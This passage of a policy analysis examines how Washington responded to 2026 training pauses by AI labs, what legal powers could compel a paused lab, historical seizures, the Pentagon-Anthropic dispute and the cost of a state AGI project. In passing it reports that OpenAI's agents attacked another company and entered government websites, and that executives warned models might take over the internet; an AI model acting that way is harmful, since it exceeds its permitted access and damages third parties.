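2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they can verify compliance.

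Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his plan, the government would mostly supervise. He modeled the evaluators on banking, where official supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff but don't decide which businesses the bank should pursue. In a later passage, quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, he called regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective way to set the pace, because it would cover those that refused to cooperate. He also wanted the labs to partner with the government to make embedded evaluators permanent.

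Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, proposed giving regulators more power than this. One proposal was a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a new model to develop a more advanced one. But this and his proposal for blocking unsafe models would only let regulators stop a lab, not force one to build a model.

On 22 November, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed that the labs agree, without the government, not to exceed a common capability ceiling until they could monitor their models better. He suggested perplexity as one measure of capability, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. OpenAI reports its logarithm, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. If these are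 natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely options, and GPT-4 among 2.5.

Pachocki expects new abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, or about two options, though he doesn't know what they will be and doesn't propose that range as the ceiling. The measure has serious problems as the basis of an agreement, because labs use different data, so their scores aren't comparable, and because training after pretraining can make a model more capable without changing the score. Altman and Brockman took up the idea in an essay on 30 November, but as Webtekno notes, they proposed no means of enforcing it. Washington would have trouble telling whether such an agreement was holding American labs back, so officials would find it hard either to approve the agreement or to be alarmed by it.

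### Trump refuses, and his advisers shrug

The administration had held back some models before the labs paused their training. In June, it used export control law to block Anthropic's two newest models for a couple of weeks. Nolan reports that officials found similar abilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to those that had worried them in Anthropic's models, and made the company postpone the general release and offer the model in tiers with restricted access. So Trump objected to a general slowdown proposed by the companies, but not to every interruption.

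Trump told reporters on 13 September that "whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). He said the United States was already "leading by a lot". The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He called the companies' concerns "a hoax" during a live phone call with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

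Trump agrees with the US-China commission that the leading country in AI will gain a decisive advantage. He did not conclude that the state needed its own programme, apparently because he thought private companies were winning. He might change his mind if a long pause erased the US lead, so his refusal in September is only weak evidence of what he would do then.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the labs the clearest answer on 13 September. He wrote that he supported a decision to be responsible if their unreleased models frightened them, but told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected Amodei of wanting rules that would protect Anthropic from newer competitors. He also pointed out that the companies had selfish reasons to slow down, since they could face enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

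Sacks treated a pause as a business decision, like a carmaker's decision to delay a new model. That is nearly the opposite of the reaction that would lead to a state project. It also fits his earlier view that if one lab failed, others would take its place. But he risked little by taking this position in September, when no lab was offering to stop for long.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said much the same on 3 October. When Axios asked him about executives who wanted regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down" (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). In the same interview he said, "We cannot lose our lead to the Chinese." These positions are compatible if the slowdown is brief or if only one lab takes part. A long, industry-wide stop would force him to choose, and nothing he said shows which he would choose.

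Vice President JD Vance was more suspicious of the labs' motives. He said on 14 September that the administration was concerned about AI's risks, but that companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt like a Trojan horse. Conservative commentators developed this complaint. The American Conservative argued that pacing would create a cartel, because established companies could afford to comply with rules that would stifle new ones. It also objected that some evaluators had ties to Anthropic, which is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) argued that governments should not dictate how fast innovators work.

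These critics disliked the proposed slowdown partly because it would give the government control over AI, and a state project would give it more. So although they were angry with the labs for wanting to slow down, they were unlikely to support nationalizing them. The administration is less consistent in its support for private enterprise. It has taken a stake in Intel and discussed stakes in AI companies, so it might disregard this objection in a crisis.

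### An accord and two task forces

On 29 September, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord. The companies would in effect police themselves, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). They agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. Amodei later said the accord recommended steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators.

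OpenAI's second training pause was probably still under way that day. If so, the White House obtained a promise of better controls from a lab that had already stopped training its most capable models. A government worried mainly about the lost training time would presumably have asked for a restart date.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead it. Trump said the force would coordinate federal efforts "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". The name is weak evidence of a plan to build superintelligence, because Trump has been trying to rename AI "super intelligence" and adopted the term in an executive order on the day of the accord.

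The force's reported charter is mostly about risk. According to the Hindustan Times, it will study biological dangers and threats to finance, energy, transport, farming, water and emergency services. It will also consider whether the law should require labs to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards. Its report to Trump will also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation.

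The force has 120 days to produce that report. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if the 120 days run from the announcement, and later if they run from the charter. The members include people who could act on a recommendation for a larger state role, such as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael. Sacks is an outside participant. The force could still recommend a government AGI programme, although the subjects in its charter point towards security rules and reporting requirements.

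Some Democrats thought the task force was too weak. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authorization, and Representative Josh Gottheimer wondered whether it was a public-relations exercise. Trahan's objection also matters for a government-run AGI project, since a task force without money or authority from Congress can't hire thousands of engineers or rent data centres for them.

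The Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October, which it announced on 5 November. The National Law Review lists six functions:

- organize criminal and civil enforcement involving AI;
- keep different investigations from interfering with each other;
- recommend enforcement priorities;
- act as the department's contact with Clayton's force;
- absorb an AI task force from January and coordinate lawsuits that the department brings;
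- write guidance on prosecutions and compliance, and advise on legislation.

The memorandum was meant to protect American leadership in AI "against compromise", mainly misuse by foreign states, international criminals and fraudsters. Prosecutors pursue people who steal or misuse models. A lab that merely stops training has committed no obvious offence, so this task force would have little reason to investigate it, though it would have more reason to investigate several labs that agreed to stop together, because their agreement might break antitrust law.

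### Calls for a state project

Congress had little chance to respond to the September pause, because the House went into recess on 17 September and was not due back until after the elections on 3 November. Before it left, Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies had an obvious responsibility to make their products safe. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, wanted "decisive action" to slow AI down.

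Representative Greg Casar replied to Amodei's second essay within hours. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," he wrote, adding that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to do it, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. Sanders had earlier proposed that the government take half the stock of the largest AI companies. Together, the two proposals would give the public a large share in the industry and forbid it to build AGI, which would be the goal of a state project.

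In these statements, Trump, Vance, Bessent, Sacks, Johnson, Jeffries and Casar responded with refusal, suspicion, encouragement to slow down, or calls for corporate responsibility, legislation or a ban. None of them proposed that the state build AGI. A serious plan would probably need support from some of these prominent figures. But Congress has 535 voting members, and hundreds of other candidates ran in November, so one of them may have proposed a state programme without attracting much national attention.

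Calls for a larger state role also came from outside government. The table lists the best-known since 2024 and leaves out people who only predicted nationalization or warned of it, such as Palantir's Alex Karp.

| Date | Who | What they wanted | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | A government-run project to build superintelligence | Private labs can't protect their models from China |
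| 2024 | Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal | Publicly owned AI alongside private companies | Depending on a few dominant companies is dangerous |
| November 2024 | US-China commission | A Manhattan Project-like programme to acquire AGI | The United States must stay ahead of China |
| 2025 | Sebastien Laye | A partnership in which the state sets the goal | An automated AI researcher could greatly speed up progress |
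| February 2026 | Sam Altman | He said a government project might be better, but called it unlikely | None given |
| By June 2026 | Bernie Sanders | Half the stock of the largest AI companies | The public should share the gains and be able to block harmful decisions |
| August 2026 | Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders | Nationalization of OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandon them | The labs are useful to the public but may never be profitable enough |
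| October 2026 | Spencer Ackerman | Confiscation of the AI companies | Unaccountable owners control a dangerous weapon |

The calls that come closest to proposing a government-run AGI project all predate the training pauses. Neither of the two calls made since August depends on a lab having paused. Ackerman published his column after OpenAI's pauses but before Anthropic announced its delay.

The table lists six calls in the 26 months from June 2024 to July 2026, or about one every four months, and two in the four months from August to November 2026. This increase could be due to chance. If calls arrived at random at the earlier rate, there would be about a 24 percent chance of two or more in any four months. The table also includes only a selection of prominent calls, and journalists were paying far more attention to AI by the autumn of 2026. A much larger increase, or calls that cited the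 pauses as their reason, would suggest that the pauses were responsible.

Public opinion had become more hostile to AI and data centres before the elections, according to The Straits Times. That hostility could lead voters to support a ban, stricter rules or public ownership, and many people who want the government to restrain AI companies would presumably object strongly if it tried to outbuild them. A poll would need to ask about a state project separately to measure support for one.

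### Beijing's reply

China's government rejected a slowdown too. It updated its framework for AI safety on 14 September, but The Straits Times reports that the safeguards were not meant to hold back Chinese companies. The state tabloid Global Times accused Amodei of proposing a quiet AI cold war to preserve an American monopoly, according to Exame (2026). The accusation had some basis, because Amodei's essay also asked Washington to tighten controls on chips and stop Chinese labs from copying American models, which he thought could extend the American lead significantly over three to five years. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* attributes the cold-war accusation to Xi Jinping himself, but a tabloid's commentary is weaker evidence of what Xi thinks. Chinese researchers were more concerned with fairness. Zhang Xuanming, who works on Alibaba's Qwen models,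 had written the day before Amodei's essay that companies with plenty of resources could withstand a pause, while those still catching up would be shut out of the frontier. Ronny He, an engineer at the Shanghai company MiniMax, asked why Americans always got to define the game and then change its rules. Meanwhile, the Chinese lab Z.ai announced that it had raised 33.5 billion yuan, about $5 billion, and would spend 60 percent of it on its next models and on a system that could train itself.

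Both governments' refusals make a verified international slowdown less likely to be available as an alternative to a state project if American labs ever stop for a long time. The two governments left some room for diplomacy. In September, Bessent discussed rogue AI agents and attacks by non-state groups with China's vice premier, He Lifeng. The United States planned to propose a system for the two countries to warn each other about serious incidents, but Trump still didn't want a broader safety deal.

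### A weak test of a long halt

The events of 2026 are reasonable evidence that a leading lab can stop important training for a week or two, or delay its next model by six weeks, without officials rushing to replace it. Trump and Sacks also still preferred to leave the technology in private hands after lab executives warned them that it might soon take over the internet.

A long halt by the whole industry would be very different from the 2026 pauses, which left officials with almost no lost work to replace. OpenAI and Anthropic never stopped all their frontier work at the same time, and OpenAI had resumed training well before Anthropic announced its delay. Chinese labs kept going throughout. On the lead figures used earlier, an 11-day pause by one lab shortens the US lead by less than two weeks.

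Washington's quiet response is only weak evidence that long pauses don't provoke state projects, as an invented example shows. Suppose you start with a 50 percent estimate that they do. If they do, you might expect even a short, partial pause to lead some senior official to propose a project 20 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if they don't. Seeing no proposal would lower your estimate to about 46 percent. After a year-long halt by every American lab, you might expect a proposal 80 percent of the time if long pauses provoke state projects, and still 5 percent if they don't. Seeing no proposal would then lower your estimate from 50 percent to about 17 percent.

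The security incidents also make the evidence harder to interpret. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company and got into government websites, so officials had reason to be glad that OpenAI was fixing its systems. They might have been less tolerant of a lab that stopped on principle while its models were behaving well. Anthropic's delay is closer to that case, but Amodei announced it only on 30 November, and it may end in January.

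Anthropic's strategy also makes a longer test unlikely. Amodei believes the company has the most influence over the rest of the industry's safety practices when it is in the lead, which gives it a reason to keep its pauses short. He concedes that it still has some influence from behind. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points to this concession and argues that Anthropic's pursuit of the lead encourages everyone else to race towards superintelligence. If Amodei came to agree, Anthropic could pause for much longer. He must decide in January whether to extend the current pause, a few weeks before Clayton's report is due.

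## What could Washington do to a lab that had stopped?

If Anthropic extends its delay in January and officials object, they will need a legal power to do much about it, and which one will depend on what they want. They might want the lab to resume training, which means getting people to do research they have decided not to do. They might want its existing models, including any it has held back. Or they might only want priority over other customers for the models already on sale. Current law works well for giving the government that priority but poorly for making a lab resume research.

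No court has ruled on most of these uses, so the answers in the table are judgements.

| Tool | Make the lab resume training | Obtain its existing models | Reserve its products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order under the Defense Production Act | Doubtful | Access to models on sale, yes; a copy of the weights, doubtful | Yes |
| Production support under the same Act | Only if the lab wants the money | Only if the lab agrees to sell | Yes, if the lab agrees |
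| Contract terms | Only if the lab has promised to, and probably not even then | Yes, if the contract provides for a copy | Yes |
| Buying shares | Yes, with enough votes to replace the board | Yes, with enough votes | Yes, with enough votes |
| Buying assets | No | Yes, if the lab will sell | No |
| Seizure | On paper, if a law allows it and the staff stay | Yes, if a law allows it | Yes, if a law allows it |

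### Priority orders

Officials would probably try the Defense Production Act (DPA) first. Under its Title I, the president can make a company accept a federal contract and put it ahead of other customers' orders, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. During the Covid pandemic, the government used the Act to give vaccine contracts priority.

Suppose the Pentagon wants guaranteed access to a paused lab's best commercial model during a war, and the lab's computers are already at capacity. A priority order would require the lab to handle the Pentagon's requests before other customers'. The lab already sells that service, so it would have little ground for refusing.

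An order to train a new model is much harder to justify. The Act covers anyone the president finds capable of performing the contract, and a lab that trained the last model is arguably capable of training another. But the Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform, except in some emergencies, and labs normally sell access to finished models rather than the training of more capable ones. The lab could also argue that it isn't capable of training the model safely, since that was why it stopped. A judge might still defer to the president on national defence, and executives who wilfully disobeyed the Act could face up to a year in prison.

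Even if the order were lawful, officials would have trouble enforcing it. An order for steel plate can specify the thickness and delivery date, but nobody knows in advance exactly what a training run will produce. Researchers who didn't want a run to succeed could therefore fall short on purpose without anyone being able to prove it.

A finished model that the lab has held back, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, is an intermediate case because it exists but the lab has never sold it. The rules also let a supplier refuse to sell a product it makes only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for that product in the previous two years. The government would presumably reply that the model is a newer version of a product the lab sells every day. The government would have a weaker claim to the weights, because the leading labs keep those and sell only access.

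The Congressional Research Service says the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The statute requires these findings for controls on a material's general distribution, so a single order to one lab might not need them.

Washington could also send the order to the lab's suppliers instead of the lab. A priority order to a cloud company could put a government customer ahead of the paused lab, and the Act protects suppliers from damages when they break other contracts to comply. This could make the pause more expensive and free computing power for somebody else, but it would not restart the lab's research.

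Officials might start by asking what the lab has. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report large training runs and the results of safety tests. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the power to demand information remained in the law.

### Production support

Title III of the Act allows the government to offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to companies that expand production for national defence. A company can decline these offers, so Title III could help a lab that wants to train faster but would be nearly useless for restarting one that has chosen to stop.

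The sums are also small by the standards of frontier AI. Congress put $1 billion into the current fund in July 2025, and the administration has spent much of it on energy. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists $42 million for a gas pipeline, up to $50 million for power lines, up to $425 million for coal plants and up to $75 million for a coal export terminal. These total up to $592 million, not counting the cost of expanding a Texas refinery. The remaining $408 million or so is about three days of Anthropic's revenue at its May rate.

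The Pentagon has requested about $30.4 billion for the Act's programmes in the 2027 fiscal year, but the large items that the Congressional Research Service highlights are chemicals, minerals and munitions. Congress must approve most purchases and subsidies above $50 million, although the president can waive some of the requirements in an emergency.

The Roll Call examples show how loosely a government can interpret national defence. Trump declared in April that natural gas capacity was critical to defence, and the Energy Department used that finding to support a pipeline that New York officials opposed. A president could make the same argument for a data centre. Several of the grants went to districts with close elections, so military need doesn't necessarily determine where the money goes.

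### An Act close to expiry

Most of the Act, including the powers to issue priority orders and fund production, expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. Congress extended the Act from January to September (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026), and a stopgap spending law then moved the date from 30 September to 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026). Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950 and two lapses in the past 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025. Another renewal is therefore likely, but a lapse could leave officials temporarily unable to use the Act against a lab.

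A House bill would renew the Defense Production Act until 2031 and restrict priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but by August nobody had introduced a Senate version. The restriction would rule out some routine uses, but it might not protect a paused lab from a determined president, who can declare a national emergency himself.

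### Contracts and ownership

A contract signed before a pause could be more useful to the government than an order issued after it. An agency could ask for several years of support, notice before the lab withdraws a model, and a copy of the weights on the government's own computers. Under those terms, the agency would still have a working model during a pause, and the lab couldn't switch it off. The model would slowly fall behind competing models, but the agency would have time to find another supplier.

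A lab's contractual promise to keep training better models would be of limited use to Washington. American courts usually award money when a contractor fails to perform, and they rarely order skilled people to do work they don't want to do. A cautious lab is also unlikely to sign a contract with such a promise.

The government could buy enough shares in the lab to elect a new board, which could then replace the chief executive and restart training. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, but at a valuation of around $1.3 trillion, a bare majority would cost at least $650 billion, and the price would rise as the government bought. Congress would have to provide the money. Anthropic also set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust with the power to elect most of its directors, and if that power survived the company's listing, even a majority of the ordinary shares might not give the government control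 of the board. A small stake like the one in Intel, which came without a board seat, would not let officials end a pause, though it would give them a reason to complain about one.

The government could instead offer to buy the lab's chips, or a licence to one of its models. A paused lab that was short of money might agree. The purchase would help the government use what already exists, but somebody else would have to do any further research.

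### Seizure

The original DPA let the president requisition private property. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let that power expire in 1953, along with the Act's powers over wages, prices and labour disputes. Ackerman's suggestion that the government use the Act to confiscate the AI companies therefore relies on a power the Act no longer contains.

Two narrower laws still allow seizure. One lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses an order for articles that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme. The other lets the president take over plants that can make arms or other necessary military supplies when the country is at war or war is imminent. Congress wrote both for factories. A general-purpose chatbot would not qualify under the first law because it is not exclusively for the armed forces, although a model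 built to a military specification might. The president would probably need a new law for any broader seizure.

He would also need money to compensate the owners, usually at market value, which for Anthropic would be about a quarter of what the federal government collects in a year. Temporary control would be cheaper, since the government could pay something like rent and cover the losses it caused. After the government held the Pewee Coal Company's mine for about five months in 1943, the company recovered $2,241.26 for the extra wages it had paid under federal orders.

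Officials who only wanted the models might try to take a copy of the weights and leave the company in private hands. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can be property, so this would probably require compensation too, though how much is unclear. The lab would keep its own copy and its customers, but the government's copy would be one more that spies could steal.

### Railroads, struck plants and steel mills

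The United States has taken over private companies several times when production stopped or officials feared that it would.

| Takeover | Trigger | Legal basis | How long it lasted | Who ran the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads, 1917 | Wartime freight jams, coal shortages and labour unrest | A 1916 army funding law that let the president take over transport in wartime | 26 months, from December 1917 to March 1920 | A federal Railroad Administration under Treasury Secretary William McAdoo, mostly using experienced railroad managers |
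| Struck war plants, 1943 to 1945 | Strikes and other labour disputes that threatened war production | The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 | Usually weeks or months; the law required return within 60 days of production recovering | The Army, the Navy or a civilian agency, usually through the existing managers |
| Steel mills, 1952 | A nationwide strike due to begin during the Korean War | No statute; President Truman claimed power under the Constitution | Just under eight weeks | Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer, who told the companies' presidents to keep running them |

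The railroads were still running in 1917, but loaded freight cars piled up near the eastern ports because competing lines did not coordinate their traffic. McAdoo made them share cars, tracks and terminals. This resembles the argument for merging the AI labs into one project, though here too the government was acting in wartime and under a clear statute. Congress guaranteed the owners their average operating income from the three years before the takeover. The government kept control for almost 16 months after the armistice, which is a reason to doubt that a state AI project would end promptly with the emergency that began it.

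During the Second World War, most seizures under the 1943 law dealt with labor disputes. The closest match to a paused lab is Montgomery Ward, a retailer whose management refused to follow the War Labor Board's orders. Soldiers carried its chairman, Sewell Avery, out of his Chicago office in April 1944. The Army took over some of the company's stores and offices that December and held them until October 1945. A district judge ruled the seizure illegal and an appeals court disagreed, but the Army returned the property before the Supreme Court could decide.

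Roosevelt stretched the idea of war production to include a department store, so a president might stretch it to include an AI lab. But at Montgomery Ward the Army only had to keep shops open and apply the board's orders on pay and union membership, not invent anything.

Truman had weaker legal support when he seized the steel mills in 1952. The steelworkers' union was about to strike, and he argued that losing steel would endanger American soldiers in Korea. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three on 2 June. Justice Hugo Black's opinion held that the president needed authority from either Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither. Justice Robert Jackson added that presidential power is weakest when it conflicts with what Congress wants, and Congress had considered and rejected such a seizure power in 1947. The workers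 then went on strike for 53 days.

A president who seized a paused lab without a new law would have much the same problem, since Congress deliberately let the requisition power lapse the year after *Youngstown*. Truman still held the mills for nearly eight weeks, and officials who held a lab that long could copy its weights. A court could give the lab back to its owners, as with a steel mill, but it would have difficulty making sure that the officials had destroyed every copy. The government might therefore obtain existing models through an unlawful seizure, even if it failed to restart training.

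### How a pause differs from a strike

A strike stops current supply, so the country quickly runs short of coal or steel and everyone can see the damage. When a lab pauses training, its existing models stay on sale and its customers may notice nothing for months. The loss is a future model that might have been better, and rivals may build something similar anyway. Officials would therefore find it harder to prove an emergency, particularly for a six-week pause. Their case would be stronger if the lab also withdrew a model that the military was using, because that would interrupt current supply.

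Workers at the railroads and steel mills also already knew how to provide what the government wanted, so federal managers could keep the same people doing the same work. The managers of a seized lab would need new research from people who might agree with the decision to stop.

In the coal and steel disputes, by contrast, the workers mainly objected to their pay, and many were willing to work once the government had taken over. At a paused lab, the executives would be the ones refusing, and the staff might take either side. If most researchers thought the pause was a mistake, new management could restart training fairly easily, since the code, the chips and probably a detailed plan would already be in place. If most supported the pause, the government might own the lab but lack the researchers it needed to restart training.

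The government can't make a lab's researchers stay. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude, and the DPA's power to impose priority orders does not cover employment contracts. Even the 1943 law, which made it a crime to encourage a strike at a seized plant, did not punish a worker merely for leaving. Congress was unwilling to force individual miners to work during a world war, so it seems unlikely to force machine-learning researchers to work now.

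Mass resignation is a realistic threat in this industry. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and the board gave way. But those employees were defending a popular chief executive and valuable shares, and they had jobs waiting at Microsoft. Staff at a seized lab might stay if the government offered them more money, or if they thought less careful people would replace them. Without the whole staff, the government could still run the models it had seized, but it would need the researchers who knew how they worked to improve them.

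### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best recent evidence of how Washington treats an uncooperative lab comes from Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 to let the Pentagon use Claude for all lawful purposes. The company was the first frontier lab to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, but it wanted to keep its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an ultimatum on 24 February, and the company refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the later court opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

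Amodei said at the time that the Pentagon had threatened both to use the DPA to remove the restrictions and to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He called the threats contradictory, because the first implied that Claude was essential to national security and the second that the company was a danger to it. Anthropic could also have challenged a DPA order by arguing that the restrictions were among its regular terms of sale, since the Commerce rules let a supplier reject a customer who won't accept those terms.

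The Pentagon chose the label, which Hegseth made formal on 3 March. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Contractors could no longer use them in Pentagon work either. In effect, the Pentagon banned the products after failing to get the fuller use it had demanded.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside the designation under the first law, which applies only to sabotage or subversion by an adversary. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) upheld the ban under the second, 2–1. That law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product's design or operation, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon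 Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but that the test depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

This reasoning doesn't obviously apply to a training pause, because a lab that declines to build its next model has not changed anything the Pentagon already uses. But the ruling could cover a lab that discovered a danger and trained an existing model to refuse more tasks, however good its reasons.

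In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the ban stands, but it covers only the Pentagon and its contractors' military work, so other agencies can still use Claude.

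The Pentagon replaced Anthropic mainly with Anthropic's competitors, starting with an OpenAI agreement for classified work. In March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that engineers had also begun in-house work on several language models for government-owned systems. That could mean installing commercial or openly available models on government computers, so it is not evidence that the Pentagon was training a frontier model.

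Officials also remained interested in what they had banned. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief from 17 former officials supporting Anthropic. The brief cites the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos and its hacking abilities. If a lab has something no competitor can match, excluding it also hurts the government, which gives officials more reason to look for a way to compel the lab.

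The dispute suggests that officials will punish a lab that defies them and then buy from somebody else. But refusing a customer differs from pausing. Anthropic kept developing better models throughout, so the dispute never threatened the American lead. It was also refusing terms that the Pentagon had demanded in public, and the government's anger seems to have been partly political, since the California judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing its views on AI. A lab that pauses disappoints all its customers equally and does not have to criticize anyone.

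The punishment would also be a poor way to end a pause. Banning a lab's products can't make it train new ones, and losing the Pentagon contract would matter little to a company that had already accepted a delay to its next model. The contract was worth at most $200 million, less than half a percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in May, though the ban on contractors probably cost the company more.

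The dispute may help explain why Washington reacted so calmly to Anthropic's pause in November. The 180-day deadline for removing Claude had passed on 2 September, so the Pentagon was already supposed to be managing without Anthropic when the pause delayed the company's next model.

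## Could the government build AGI without the cautious labs?

If officials couldn't make a paused lab resume training, they could try to get the work done elsewhere. They would probably succeed, because other American companies have most of what the work requires and several want to do it. But the more easily the government can buy the work from willing companies, the less reason it has to set up its own lab.

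### Who holds what a project would need

The federal government owns very little of the computing power an AGI project would need. El Capitan, a supercomputer the Energy Department built for nuclear weapons research, has about 44,000 processors suitable for AI. In 2025 the department announced another machine with 100,000 newer Nvidia chips. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have millions of chips, and the labs are building so many data centres that *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) describes them as turning into "hyperscalers", the industry's word for the largest cloud companies.

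Utilities and data-centre developers control most of the power supply. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* reports that economists expect the Democrats' wins in the November midterms to make data centres slower and more expensive to build. A government project could avoid some local opposition by using federal sites such as Oak Ridge, but it would still need power lines across other people's land.

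Congress could raise more money than any company, but it would have to spend much more on research and development than it does now. The whole federal research and development budget was about $189 billion in fiscal 2025, and the administration proposed $154 billion for 2026, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) finds that the four big technology companies spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

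Most of the researchers work for private labs. The government could get around civil-service pay limits by hiring a contractor to run the laboratory, as the University of California ran Los Alamos. The contractor would still have to compete with employers who pay partly in shares.

The best models also belong to the labs, but a state project could start from an open model and be only a few months behind. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, though, which would be awkward for a project meant to beat China. The government would find it harder to learn how the labs select their data and which of their experiments failed, because labs keep these secret.

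### What a Manhattan Project would buy today

The four technology companies' spending in a single quarter exceeds the combined cost of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the Manhattan Project at about $22 billion over five fiscal years and Apollo at about $98 billion over 14, in 2008 dollars. Prices have risen by roughly half since then, so the totals are about $33 billion and $150 billion in today's money.

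Comparing spending as a share of GDP is fairer because the economy has grown. Each programme peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP, a little below the 0.5 percent that Barnett and Scher use. US GDP is now roughly $32 trillion, so 0.4 percent would be about $130 billion a year.

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimated how large a training run such a programme could buy. They assumed $244 billion a year for three years, or 0.8 percent of GDP, which was the share that went to all of NASA at its peak and is about twice the figure for Apollo alone. Their main calculation is:

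0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × (2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second per dollar) × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

The first 0.8 is the share of the money that buys hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with a dollar buying 30 percent more computing power each year. The chips run for 100 days at 40 percent of their top speed, and the final 2 accounts for less precise arithmetic, which is twice as fast. A second method, based on Nvidia's sales, gave about 3 × 10²⁹. Berg and Ho settled on 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4 and roughly two years ahead of the existing trend.

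| Spending | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942 to 1946 | $33 billion in total, today's dollars | 0.4% in the peak year |
| Apollo, 1960 to 1973 | $150 billion in total, today's dollars | 0.4% in the peak year |
| A programme with the same peak share now | $130 billion a year | 0.4% |
| Berg and Ho's scenario | $244 billion a year for three years | 0.8% a year |
| All federal research and development, fiscal 2025 | $189 billion | 0.6% |
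| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 | $720 billion to $740 billion | 2.3% |

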